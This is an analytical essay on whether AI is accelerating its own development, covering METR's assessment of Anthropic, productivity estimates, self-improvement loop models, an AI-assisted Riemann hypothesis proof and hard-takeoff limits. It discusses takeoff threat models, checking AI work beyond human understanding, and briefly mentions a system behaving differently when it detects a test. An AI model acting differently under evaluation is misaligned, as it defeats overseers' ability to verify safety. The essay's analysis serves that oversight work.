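On Anthropic's graph, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. At the old pace, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months. Mythos Preview therefore came about four months early by Katja Grace's measure, which counts how many years of past progress a jump skips. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a lead of about seven months in exploiting software flaws, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

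The higher estimate of the speed-up is fragile because it depends on a very short interval. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the eight-point gain would have taken four months, a rate of 24 points a year, which is only about one and a half times the old pace. Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive result, although at least one older model's score in his graph doesn't match the public figure. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

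The cause of the improvement matters as much as its size. Anthropic interviewed the staff responsible and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. It didn't publish the details. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt suspected that much of the improvement came from larger or better pretraining. Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new class of models bigger than Opus, which would also explain why the next Opus model showed no jump.

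Staff also estimated, in an informal poll, that the model made them about four times as productive. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a response by Greenblatt whose title begins "If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive". Even if the poll was right, it measured how much the model could help with later research, not how Anthropic had made it.

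The evidence suggests a real but small jump, equal to a few months of progress and made mainly by people. It resembles the single jump in the earlier example much more than the accelerating loop. It is also a reason to doubt how much notice a gradual change would give, since a company can skip several months of expected progress in one release without any self-improvement.

### How far behind are the others?

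Hanson's doubts about a single winner depend on competitors staying close. In 2008 he wrote that gaps between competitors narrow when information leaks and when they share designs. Gaps also narrow when competitors need inputs from one another, because the winner's gains then also benefit its suppliers. They widen when resources are unequal, when competitors keep secrets, and when winning one prize helps the winner win again. He thought that information leaked much more easily than in the days when one species could displace another, and he expected this trend to continue.

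Yudkowsky accepts that countries have not pulled far ahead of one another because knowledge gained in one soon leaks to the rest. A reply under *Surprised by Brains* applies this point to his favorite precedent, the human brain. Chimpanzees could not copy the genes behind it, but people constantly copy one another's inventions, and rival AI developers could do the same unless something stopped them.

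So far the leading developers have had close competitors. *Lossy self-improvement* describes two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating their hold on the best models. When Anthropic was preparing Mythos, Greenblatt reported that OpenAI was developing its own new generation, known as Spud. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues cited an estimate that China's best models, many of which anyone can download, were about four months behind the leaders. These gaps are small by the standards of most industries, but they are based mainly on what outsiders can see, and a company that keeps its best model to itself may be further ahead than it looks.

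If progress speeds up, a competitor that stays the same number of months behind can fall further behind in ability. At the pace before Mythos Preview, a four-month lag was a gap of about five points on Anthropic's index. At the higher of Anthropic's two later estimates of the pace, it would be about 22 points. In the 17-month example of a loop that speeds up, the leader's software in the fifth month is about twice as good as that of a competitor running the same loop four months behind. By month 17, it is more than 20 times as good.

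Copying could keep the gap smaller than that, but automation may end one of the main ways ideas spread between companies, which is researchers changing employers. The AI systems that do a company's research stay on its servers unless somebody steals them. Still, rivals with similar models may make the same discoveries independently. The leader's advantage would last longest if its best improvements came from experiments that others didn't have the chips to repeat.

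## How far has AI already sped up AI research?

Anyone can track when new AI models are released, but only the companies that build them can see how much of the development work AI does. Most of the figures they publish cover one kind of work, such as writing code. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, use its internal data to estimate how much faster Anthropic's AI was improving overall.

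### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They saw test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and records of training compute, headcount and algorithmic efficiency. They also held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. Anthropic refused a few requests for data, and the interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics.

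The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score on which Mythos Preview stood out. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the old pace was roughly 15.5 points a year, as Anthropic estimated in April, the new pace is about 29.

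This estimate depends partly on models that the public has never used. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7-fold speed-up Anthropic reported when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer internal models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express lists three of them, whose training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. The internal models' scores continue along the steeper line, which makes it much harder to argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Zvi acknowledges that one could still argue this from the public models alone.

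The confidence interval covers only one way of drawing the trend. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, in which case its own record exaggerates the speed-up, or it may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than they do. After weighing the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

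Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by a different route. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports his objection that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which would normally bring a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, the trend is only about 1.4 times as steep as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were just the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. That may well be true, but readers have to trust evidence they can't see. Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced.

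#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the whole 1.9-fold estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. The guess is very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic used more compute than the year before, but its compute was also growing during the earlier period, so compute could explain the steeper trend only if it had grown faster than before. Other kinds of spending could still have contributed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in inputs such as spending can apparently account for much of the speed-up. They don't determine how much AI contributed.

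The timing only loosely fits the idea that AI caused the acceleration. Rodriguez dates its start to around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but according to Rodriguez they can't explain why it has lasted.

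AI mostly helps people instead of replacing them. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company finds promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded AI can't yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. But Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions.

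#### Bottlenecks and blind spots

METR also looked for anything that would stop further progress over the next 12 months and found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. It has little confidence in this result because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

The finding is good evidence against an early stall at Anthropic, but weaker evidence about a software-driven intelligence explosion, because Anthropic's compute is still growing. A shortage of chips for experiments might not show while new chips keep arriving.

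The index mainly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic may have sped up less on vaguer work, such as deciding what to investigate. The index can also miss real progress. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests haven't started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who could see the redacted evidence were unsure how to fit it together, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material made METR take the twofold estimate more seriously, but METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

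#### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its AI development.

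In August, Anthropic publicly reported that the speed-up was less than twofold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the company's private numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

On November 9, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably did not meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, the company declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the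 company's research is heading.

Five days before the filing, Sam McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing. His statement, printed by ETV Bharat, also promised an account of where the company stood against its policy and of new security measures. The analysis would be most useful if it separated AI's contribution from other causes, because readers can't follow that part of METR's reasoning.

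### What the companies' figures measure

The table below lists Chan and colleagues' figures for Anthropic alongside two others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the volume of code per engineer, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents finish research tasks.

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 80 percent in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025 | AI's share of approved code |
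| Anthropic | About 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years | Lines of code per engineer |
| Anthropic | 26 percent in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March | Research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision |
| OpenAI | 46 percent in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March | Tasks of two to four human hours that AI finishes unaided, among those that staff give it |

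None of these figures measures how much faster the company's AI is improving, though the 26 percent comes closest. If AI did that share of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Most of a twofold speed-up would therefore have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead, which matches what Anthropic's staff told METR.

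OpenAI's figure doubled in seven months, but it covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. They probably give AI harder work as it improves, so the figure could understate AI's progress. It also combines kinds of work with very different success rates, such as 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

Naam uses the same kind of data to argue that AI is far less capable in real research than on benchmarks. By his calculation, OpenAI's AI succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, even after he allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Forecasts that extend METR's benchmark of task length would suggest figures 33 and 41 times as high, respectively.

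Part of this gap exists because the two sources measure human time differently. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while OpenAI's researchers are experts in their own projects. An expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast as a generally skilled programmer. A full tenfold difference would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to about threefold.

The 16-minute and 46 percent figures can both be right, because success falls only gradually as tasks get longer. An 80 percent success rate is still a serious problem for automation, because an AI that succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time completes ten steps in a row without an error only about 11 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it would do so about 90 percent of the time. An agent that can detect its own failures can try again, so automating a long project depends as much on checking results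 as on getting them right the first time.

AI models' test scores can rise much faster than AI research speeds up. Tom's Hardware describes an Anthropic test in which each new model has to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's training runs didn't become 52 times as fast as a result, because engineers have usually already removed the worst inefficiencies from code that runs on thousands of chips.

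### Why individual gains exceed the overall speed-up

Anthropic itself warns that eightfold growth in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When code takes less effort to write, people write programs that would not have been worth the trouble before, such as an extra chart or a tool for a single experiment. Writing code is also only part of a researcher's job. If it takes up 30 percent of the working week and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes about 1.4 times as fast.

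METR's Thomas Kwa argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive (summarized in METR's *Notes*). The total gain may well be larger, because AI also helps with reading, planning and analysis.

Staff give much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. It had similar doubts about a staff survey in its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, because the survey had too few participants and its questions were too coarse. METR's past research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate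 answers to such questions.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a stricter interpretation of the fourfold estimate from April, which is easy to agree to without thinking through what it means. For the estimate to hold, Anthropic would have to be equally happy to lose all its AI assistance if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. According to the post, a gain that large was very unlikely with the AI of the time.

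Even an accurate estimate of the gain in individual productivity would exceed the speed-up of AI progress as a whole. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, explains why by working backwards from a twofold speed-up.

Suppose training compute and better algorithms each normally contribute half of AI's progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double:

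½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of chips isn't growing any faster than before, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of researchers' productivity. Algorithms that improve three times as fast then require researchers who are nine times as productive. The same steps turn each estimate of productivity into an overall speed-up:

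| Gain in researchers' productivity | Where the figure comes from | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Kwa's minimum | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | April poll, Mythos Preview | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 times | Earlier poll, Mythos 5 | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | October poll, internal model | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need an ever larger boost from AI to keep up the new pace. She estimates that they would now have to be about ten times as productive for overall progress to be twice as fast.

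Her estimate is surprisingly close to the staff's own figure of 12, but the match is only weak confirmation. The calculation assumes that researchers and chips are fairly good substitutes, and the companies' data do not establish whether they are. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 instead of 1, a twelvefold gain in productivity would make algorithmic progress only about 1.8 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. Then either the polls would be even less accurate, or much of the measured acceleration would have other causes.

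### Are discoveries coming faster?

If AI is making research faster, the number of discoveries should also be rising. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for this in public records. They report in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and the discovery of mathematical results somewhat, though mathematics is harder to measure. They saw no dramatic acceleration in the discovery of optimizations, such as more efficient algorithms.

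Optimizations are the category closest to the software loop, so this result counts against a large speed-up in AI research. But it is weak evidence, because an AI company has a strong reason to keep a better training method secret, while someone who finds a security flaw or a proof usually has more reason to announce it. According to METR's note, it is quite plausible that companies make discoveries they don't disclose.

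The observation about mathematics is already out of date. In September, Naam cited an AI-generated proof from OpenAI that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He expects AI to become superhuman in fields where machines can check every answer, but doubts that this ability will extend to the judgment AI research requires.

### How close is the loop to sustaining itself?

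A twofold speed-up doesn't show that progress will go on accelerating. Anthropic's chips and spending grew throughout the period, and AI could double the pace once and then leave it there. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether progress would keep speeding up if training compute, human labour and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires:

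a + (b × c) > 1

Each letter is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. The letter a is the change in the rate of algorithmic improvement when existing algorithms get better, leaving out AI's help, and it is below 1 when ideas get harder to find. The letter b is the change in that rate when AI becomes more capable, and c is the change in AI capability when algorithms get better. Under full automation, with research labour proportional to software quality, the condition is the same as r being above 1. The version with a, b and c also applies while people still do part of the work.

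Cunningham and colleagues find that for AI progress to accelerate in a self-sustaining way, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability, would have to make AI research and development at least 15 percent more productive. From the gains that engineers have reported since coding agents launched, they estimate that each point adds about 9 percent. At that rate, productivity would double every eight points instead of the required five.

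The later polls at Anthropic give a similar result. Between April and October, self-reported productivity tripled, from 4 to 12 times the level without AI. If Anthropic's index rose at 29 points a year, it gained about 14 or 15 points in those six months, so productivity grew by roughly 8 percent per point. The return would be 15 percent if the index had gained only eight points. The polls probably overstate productivity, but that affects this calculation only if the degree of exaggeration changed between April and October.

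Naam estimated in September that the loop was much further from the threshold and would have to become roughly 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. He expects AI to eventually improve itself without people, but thinks diminishing returns will prevent a runaway unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough.

Two facts in his argument have held up well. He noted that Anthropic's AI collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of research tasks but completed none entirely by itself, and in October METR still found no major autonomous contributions. He also relied on OpenAI's short task lengths, which by his own calculation had barely changed by November.

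METR's estimate of the overall speed-up is harder to reconcile with such a weak loop. On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak would have a return of only 1.5 to 3 percent per point. We can combine each possible return with the 29 points that Anthropic gained in a year, and then convert productivity into overall progress with Cotra's assumptions:

| Return per point | Gain in productivity after 29 points | Pace of overall progress |
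|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 percent | 2.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 9 percent | 12 times | 2.2 times |
| 15 percent | 58 times | 4.3 times |

This check is rough, because the strength of a loop has more than one definition. It also ignores any help from AI before October 2025 and treats Anthropic's index as equivalent to Epoch's. Even so, Naam's estimate fits only the bottom of METR's range, where overall progress is about 1.3 times as fast. METR's central estimate fits a return of around 9 percent much better. Nothing in METR's range of 1.3 to 3 suggests that the return averaged 15 percent over the year.

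In his November response to METR, Naam attributed much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with its competitors. If he is right, the true speed-up could be close to the 1.4 that METR found across all developers, and the loop would be weaker than Cunningham and colleagues estimate. Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot rule this out.

Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the return has risen recently, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. An average over the whole period since coding agents appeared would hide a recent rise, so 9 percent could be too low for the newest models. To find out, the researchers ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending, and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

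## When would AI capability pass beyond what people can do or follow?

AI can outdo every person at a task long before its work becomes too hard for people to follow. It may reach some results that no person could have reached but that an expert can read and confirm. Other results may be too long or too strange for anyone to follow, although people can still check them with a computer program or an experiment. People can neither follow nor check a third kind of result, and have to take it on trust.

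The self-improvement loop only needs AI to be better than people at AI research, so it can run at full strength while people still check every design. But in a hard takeoff, capability also passes beyond the human range, which requires AI whose work people can neither follow nor check. Superhuman performance doesn't show that AI has reached that point. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and anyone can still tell how good chess programs are by looking at who wins.

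### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky thinks the human range is narrow. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he describes a scale of intelligence that runs from mice and chimpanzees through people to minds far beyond them. The "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same point on that scale because their brains have nearly the same design. An AI that moved steadily up this scale might look stupid for years and then pass both of them in quick succession.

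The history of AI supports this only in part. AI Impacts has estimated that board game programs took decades to get from a beginner's level to better than the best human players. Programs have sometimes crossed the upper part of the human range much faster. In spring 2025, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 20 points per question on the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals' lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

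| Task | Part of the human range | Time AI took |
|---|---|---|
| Draughts (checkers) | Beginner to better than the best player | about 38 years |
| Chess | Beginner to better than the best player | about 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than the best player | more than 30 years |
| Go | No threat to professionals to far better than them | about 2 years |
| Recognizing objects in photographs | Untrained person to trained person | about 3 years |
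| Forecasting | 20 points behind professionals to a tie | about 1 year |
| Mathematics | Gold-medal standard at a school contest to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 16 months |

The human range in chess is wide. A beginner might have an Elo rating of 800 and a world champion one of 2,800, which by the Elo formula gives the champion odds of 100,000 to 1. Yudkowsky could reply that Elo measures skill, and that two people with almost identical brains can differ enormously in skill after one of them has practiced for twenty years. I think both points are right. A narrow range of brain designs suggests that no great obstacle separates an average mind from an excellent one, but AI still has to acquire the skills.

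A crossing can also be slow because progress is slow, rather than because the range is wide. For most of those decades, a small number of researchers wrote game programs for computers much weaker than today's. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conservatively estimate that effective compute, which combines more chips, better chips and better algorithms, now grows about tenfold a year. If going from beginner to champion in some field took a million times more effective compute, AI would need six years at that pace, or about seven months if progress became ten times as fast. If it took a hundred times more, AI would need two years at the current pace, or about ten weeks at the faster one.

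### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics gives the best recent example of AI going beyond what people had managed. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is roughly the conjecture that the prime numbers are spread out as evenly as they could be. More exactly, the conjecture is that the nontrivial zeros of a function Riemann studied all lie on one line.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from existing approaches to the hypothesis. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that a proof might come around 2050. A week before a proof appeared, forecasters on Metaculus still expected one in 2035, according to Zvi's *Claude and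 Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20 after about six weeks of work with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how they divided the work. Alpöge started from a 1969 argument that settles a similar question in a simpler branch of mathematics. That argument relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so he substituted a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and other crucial steps. Alpöge acknowledged that he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument.

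The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. At ten seconds a line, a person working full time would need almost 24 years to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day.

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't require understanding it. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, whether or not anybody knows why the step is there. The kernel could have a bug, but as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers used on the Riemann Hypothesis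 proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

People still have to understand what the theorem says, because Lean confirms that a proof establishes the claim written in the file, but not that the claim correctly states the famous problem. This was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because its statement is short and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a version to compare the claim with.

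#### Understanding comes later

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000 lines, which a person could read in five or six weeks. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the shortest version and found no errors.

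Rubinstein is also turning the argument into ordinary mathematics, with help from several AI models. His 265-page draft of November 22 still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. By the start of December he had explained the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Others had published accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but AI had done much of the writing and no independent mathematician had reviewed either in full. Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

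The length of the code doesn't show that people will never understand it. Claude's earlier translation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean took 11 days and 13 million lines, according to Anthropic, but specialists had understood that proof since the 1990s. A mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same translation told The Next Web, in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

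The Riemann proof therefore went beyond what people had been able to do, and they do not yet understand it, but they can check it and will probably catch up. A hard takeoff might not give them time to catch up. If people needed eight weeks to understand each new AI system and a new one arrived every two weeks, four more would arrive by the time they understood the first.

People can also fall behind because there is too much to read. AI has solved hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems since September, and Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* describes thousands of pages of proofs that mathematicians have yet to work through. An expert might be able to follow any one of these proofs but not all of them. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medalist, warns in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians who rely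 on AI risk losing direct experience of mathematical understanding. That loss could reduce what people can do or follow while AI becomes more capable.

### Why AI research is harder to check

Many mathematical problems are hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check. For example, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, on a Sunday afternoon in July 2026. Other people had verified the result by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026).

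People can check some AI research results without understanding them. When Andrej Karpathy's agent cut the training time of his chatbot, he could confirm the gain by running the new code and timing it, whether or not he understood why it was faster.

A research strategy can be hard to judge even after it has been tried. Suppose a company can afford one very large training run this year, and its AI recommends an unfamiliar design over the one its staff would have chosen. If the run succeeds, the company still won't know whether the staff's design would have done better. If it fails, the AI's design may have been bad, or it may have been good but badly implemented. The result also comes months after the decision, and by then the AI may have made many more recommendations that depend on the first.

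A new AI system is easier to test than a strategy, but tests cover only the situations someone thought to include. Suppose a safety team wants to show that a system does something dangerous in fewer than one task in a million. By a standard rule of thumb, if N independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/N. The team would need to run three million tasks without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only if the system's real work resembled the tests and the system didn't behave differently when it detected a test.

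AI systems also have no equivalent of the theorem at the top of the file, because nobody has written a precise definition of "honest" or "safe" that a program could check a neural network against. A lack of understanding matters more for AI systems than for proofs. A correct proof stays correct, but an AI system keeps acting in new situations, and people who understood how it worked could predict some of what it would do there.

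If AI systems are hard to check, self-improvement may be slower as well as more dangerous. Genewein and colleagues list evaluation among the possible bottlenecks on the way to superintelligence. AI systems improve through feedback, and nobody has a fast, reliable way to score general ability above the human level. Without reliable scores, self-improvement may stall or even make the systems worse. Developers could use AI systems as evaluators, which might let self-improvement continue, but people would have to trust those systems' judgments.

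After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky argued that its methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He is probably right about the parts of AI research that resemble Karpathy's experiment. The proof is much weaker evidence that AI will become good at choosing what to build next.

### How much room is there above human level?

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that the idea of climbing a scale of intelligence is mistaken, because intelligence is always specialized for particular problems. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, would probably not survive long, since it evolved to control a human body in human surroundings.

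Chollet also argues that a mind can achieve only what its environment allows. People ten thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today, but they had no writing, laboratories or universities. If most human ability comes from civilization, a better brain would not by itself produce an intelligence explosion. He adds that science already uses its discoveries to make further discoveries, and that its progress has been roughly steady despite huge growth in the number of scientists.

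Yudkowsky replied the same year that humans built spacecraft with brains that evolved for life on the savanna. If such brains count as specialized, a specialized intelligence can still do a great deal. The Riemann proof also supports part of Yudkowsky's case. Claude relied on centuries of human mathematics, as Chollet would expect, but it learned that mathematics in training and needed no body or laboratory to go further. Chollet's point about the environment is stronger in medicine or engineering, where a more intelligent system would still have to wait for experiments.

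#### What could lie above

*From AGI to ASI*, written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, considers it unlikely that AI will stop near human level, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems. Computers can run faster, read several books in seconds, and copy a system with everything it has learned. Copies can also share what each learns. These advantages grow with computing power, and people can't acquire them in the same way.

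Genewein and colleagues set a very high bar for superintelligence. The system would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and take at most about a tenth of the time. That amounts to hundreds of thousands of years of expert work in a year. AI could leave the human range, as this debate uses the term, well before it meets that bar.

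They also consider defining AI as superintelligent once it does equally well with or without human help. They prefer their own definition, but this one gives a practical test of whether people still contribute. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, teams of people and computers could beat computers alone at chess, but today a person adds little or nothing to the best programs. Mathematics hasn't clearly reached that stage. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* describes the Riemann proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries that neither could make alone.

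In theory, the scale of intelligence continues far above human level. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined a score for intelligence as average performance across all tasks that a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. Hutter also described an ideal agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, and brute-force methods of approximating it need rapidly growing amounts of compute for steady gains. The theory doesn't show how far above human level a system could get with the compute people could obtain.

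#### Where it could stop

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists several limits on how capable AI could become. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. The available matter and energy set a lower limit on intelligence. Even the best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows, and neural networks may never come close to making the best use of that chip. Training data may lack information about some skills, especially ones people can't put into words. Self-improvement could also stall earlier because of a weakness in the AI that started it.

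Progress stops at whichever ceiling is lowest, so one intelligence explosion could end at a very different level from another. A hard takeoff only needs every ceiling to be above the human range, even if AI never gets near the limits of physics.

*From AGI to ASI* discusses several possible limits on AI capability, the lowest of which is the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis by co-author Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed. Genewein and colleagues consider a modern model trained on just as much text, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton's time onwards. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would have no concept of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. If AI has to form new concepts by observing and testing the physical world, it will improve only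 as fast as experiments allow, and the takeoff would probably be soft.

The Riemann proof doesn't settle this. Rubinstein's explanation connects the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, which mathematicians have studied since the nineteenth century. The proof may therefore be a new combination of human concepts, which the barrier hypothesis allows. But the proof shows that combining existing concepts can take AI further than almost any expert expected, so the barrier might still be above the human range in some fields.

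### When a measure goes to infinity

Many models of a takeoff measure efficiency, meaning how much work AI does with a given amount of compute. Even unlimited efficiency would not necessarily make AI more intelligent. A program that plays perfect noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) could be improved to run on a billionth of the compute, and it could still do no better than draw against a careful opponent.

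Ord makes the same point about AI in general. A company with unlimited compute could have its AI practice endlessly on problems whose answers a program can check, but performance might level off on problems where nobody has a clean way to score the answers. Growth in efficiency alone would therefore produce more AI workers, but not necessarily more intelligent ones. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower bound on what could happen, because the additional workers could also look for ways to make AI more intelligent. Having more workers does not guarantee that they would find any.

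Some measures, such as Ord's example of the average time between mistakes, can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. A system that completes 99 percent of its tasks correctly makes a mistake about once in 100 tasks:

| Tasks completed correctly | Average number of tasks per mistake |
|---|---|
| 99 percent | 100 |
| 99.9 percent | 1,000 |
| 99.99 percent | 10,000 |
| 100 percent | infinite |

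The right-hand column seems to explode, while the left-hand column rises by a single percentage point. Ord compares this to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole, which gave an infinite value at its edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates and not from the black hole.

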